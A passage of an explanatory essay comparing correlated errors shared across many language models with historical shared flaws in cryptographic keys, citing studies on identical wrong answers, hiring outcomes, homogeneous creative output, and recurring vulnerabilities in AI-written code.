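Using a second product protected people from most of the key flaws, provided it didn't share the faulty part. This protection is weaker with language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

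| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they share a larger proportion of them with other models. The researchers also had 20 models rank résumés for the same job, and assumed that 20 firms each used a different model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

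Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same data, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Knight and Leveson had suggested a similar explanation for the errors shared among their 27 programs, which was that programmers made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

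But the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from the models' own mistakes, so the more alike the models in a sample are, the harder it is to measure their similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the method treated the questions those models all got wrong as hard and found almost no excess agreement. The excess reappeared as the team added models from other companies.

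This dispute matters more for the remedy than for the harm, because users receive the same wrong answer either way. If the cause is shared training, a differently trained model might help, but if the question is hard, users need a better model or an expert.

Tests on newer models also show that adding more of them helps less than their number suggests. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on how often pairs failed together predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure comes from 17 of 330 problems and has a plausible range of 3% to 8%. Every model would also appear to fail a problem if its answer key were wrong, so a few such mistakes could change the result noticeably.

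*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested models as judges of other text. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which by a standard formula makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)).

Choosing models from different developers doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

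p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of the claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%, and with 0.26, 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and between model families, respectively, when they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The measured rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them, and with another way of reading the judgements it rose slightly. A more accurate second model would usually help more than a merely different one.

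*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for language-model agents in financial markets. The agents failed together when the information was adversarial, so errors were five to seven times those in a baseline with only random noise. Using models from more providers didn't address the main cause.

The models' errors overlap only partly. A Debian machine with the faulty patch could not generate a secure key, but for about 95% of the problems, at least one of the 67 models found a right answer.

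### Similar answers where nothing is wrong

Models also give similar answers to questions with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly replied that time is a river.

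For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired responses at random, and these pairs had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will score highly even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of same-request pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain the whole effect.

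The metaphor was also a favourable example, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Still, the river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 responses about time. Neither group measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

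Similarity is a defect in itself only when an output has to be unpredictable, as a key or password does. Two people with the same private key can read each other's messages, but sharing a metaphor only makes their writing less original. When an output doesn't have to be unpredictable, similarity matters because errors may be shared too.

### Hidden defects, reusable attacks and old output

Of a model's ordinary outputs, code most resembles a key, because both can work perfectly and still be insecure. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation programs. The same kinds of vulnerability appeared in the same kinds of program whichever model wrote them, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. A skilled reviewer could have found many of these flaws by reading a single program, whereas no one can detect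 most weak keys by examining them individually.

A rejected applicant can't tell from one rejection whether the model treats a group unfairly. Even a large sample can hide the problem if the analyst pools all positions, as the pymetrics data show. US guidelines treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, Black applicants' rate was 90% of white applicants' rate, which passes. When Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a statistically significant failure against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Finding a shared prime likewise requires the right comparison as well as enough keys.

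Attackers can reuse some of their work against model-written programs. Kordonsky and colleagues built tables that link an application's visible features to its likely flaws. An attacker has to build such a table only once for each model and can then use it on any application that the model wrote. The patterns persisted across rewordings of the original requests. But the attacker has to know or infer which model wrote the target, and the prediction only suggests where to look, whereas a match in the Debian list gave the attacker the private key.

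*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others with a similar structure. By contrast, a thief who learned to exploit Coldcard's generator could not use the same search on wallets from CryptoJS.

Introducing a better model doesn't fix a program that an older model wrote, or reverse the older model's rejection of an applicant. Saved output is like an old key in this respect, but most answers are used for less time than a key, which stays in use until someone replaces it.

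### Differences that make the AI case milder or worse

The AI case is milder because a reader can often check a single answer from a model by looking up a fact or redoing a calculation, while the owner of a weak key usually had nothing to compare it with. Checking still takes effort, and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research showing that developers trust generated code too much and skip reviews. Models can do some of this checking. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models reviewed flawed code that they had written and detected 70 of 89 flaws. Asking them to write secure code had improved the results by only four percentage points. A developer who relied on the same model would probably have shipped the other 19 flaws.

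The wording of a request affects the errors too. In Żatuchin's lottery test, Grok repeated its most common combination far more often with some wordings than with others, so people who ask different questions won't all receive the same mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers. This variation limits the damage but makes testing harder, because researchers can't list every possible request the way they could list all 294,912 possible Debian keys of a given size.

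Companies also replace models quickly, in a market Chen describes as "fast-churning". Irregular tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and by September Żatuchin was testing GPT-5.6. A mistake may disappear when the model that makes it is replaced, whereas people were still using Debian's weak keys after 16 years. But a new model can repeat old mistakes, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. A new model can also expose millions of users to a new mistake at once.

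The AI case is worse because there is no exact standard for a correct answer. Once Coinspect knew how CryptoJS generated its phrases, it could identify the weak ones. There is no similar test for whether a model ranked two job applicants correctly or gave good advice about a divorce. Even experts may disagree, so a systematic error can look like a reasonable opinion, and nobody has a clear reason to correct past decisions.

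Many model errors also do harm without an attacker. A weak key is harmless until someone exploits it, which gave Estonia time to prepare new card software. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, it can hurt the first person who follows the advice. A thief with a stolen key has every reason to stay quiet, but accidental harm isn't deliberately concealed, and patients and customers may complain.

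For most everyday questions, a shared model's errors are less serious than a shared key flaw, probably mainly because people can check the answers. The errors are worse where a model makes many decisions that nobody reviews individually and that have no agreed correct answer, as in hiring. Code falls in between, because tests and reviews can find its flaws but many people skip them.

### What a fingerprint or a population-wide scan would be

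Infineon's fingerprint both identified the component that had made a key and showed that the key had the flaw. Tests for AI output usually do only one of these. GitGuardian's character patterns indicate which passwords probably came from a language model, while an attacker who knows which model wrote a program can use Kordonsky and colleagues' tables to predict its likely flaws.

Gorbett and colleagues devised a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It gives two models a pair of contradictory statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asks about each separately. If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error.

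Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test proves at least six shared errors but misses the other four, where both models accept only the false statement. In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself would pass the test more often without necessarily being right more often.

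A population-wide scan would examine output already in use, as researchers did with public keys from across the internet. Some studies have done this in part. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files whose authors had credited an AI tool, which found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. GitGuardian searched 34 million passwords, and the pymetrics study covered 4.2 million applications. Each study was done only once, and the GitHub searches could cover only what people had made public.

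The main obstacle to finding a model's repeated errors is access. Anyone can collect websites' public keys, but most conversations with a model are private, so the company that runs it is in the best position to look. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues got their data through an agreement with pymetrics that did not let the company edit or veto the research. Similar agreements with AI companies could let outsiders count errors without publishing the conversations.

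Researchers can also question the models directly, much as Švenda and colleagues generated their own keys on smartcards. Chen's reported experiments cost only about $270. Organisations that publish model rankings already put the same questions to many models, so they could track shared errors with the data they have. Kim and colleagues urged them to do so continuously and called such analysis "surprisingly rare". This tracking would show which mistakes the models share, but not how many people had received or acted on them.
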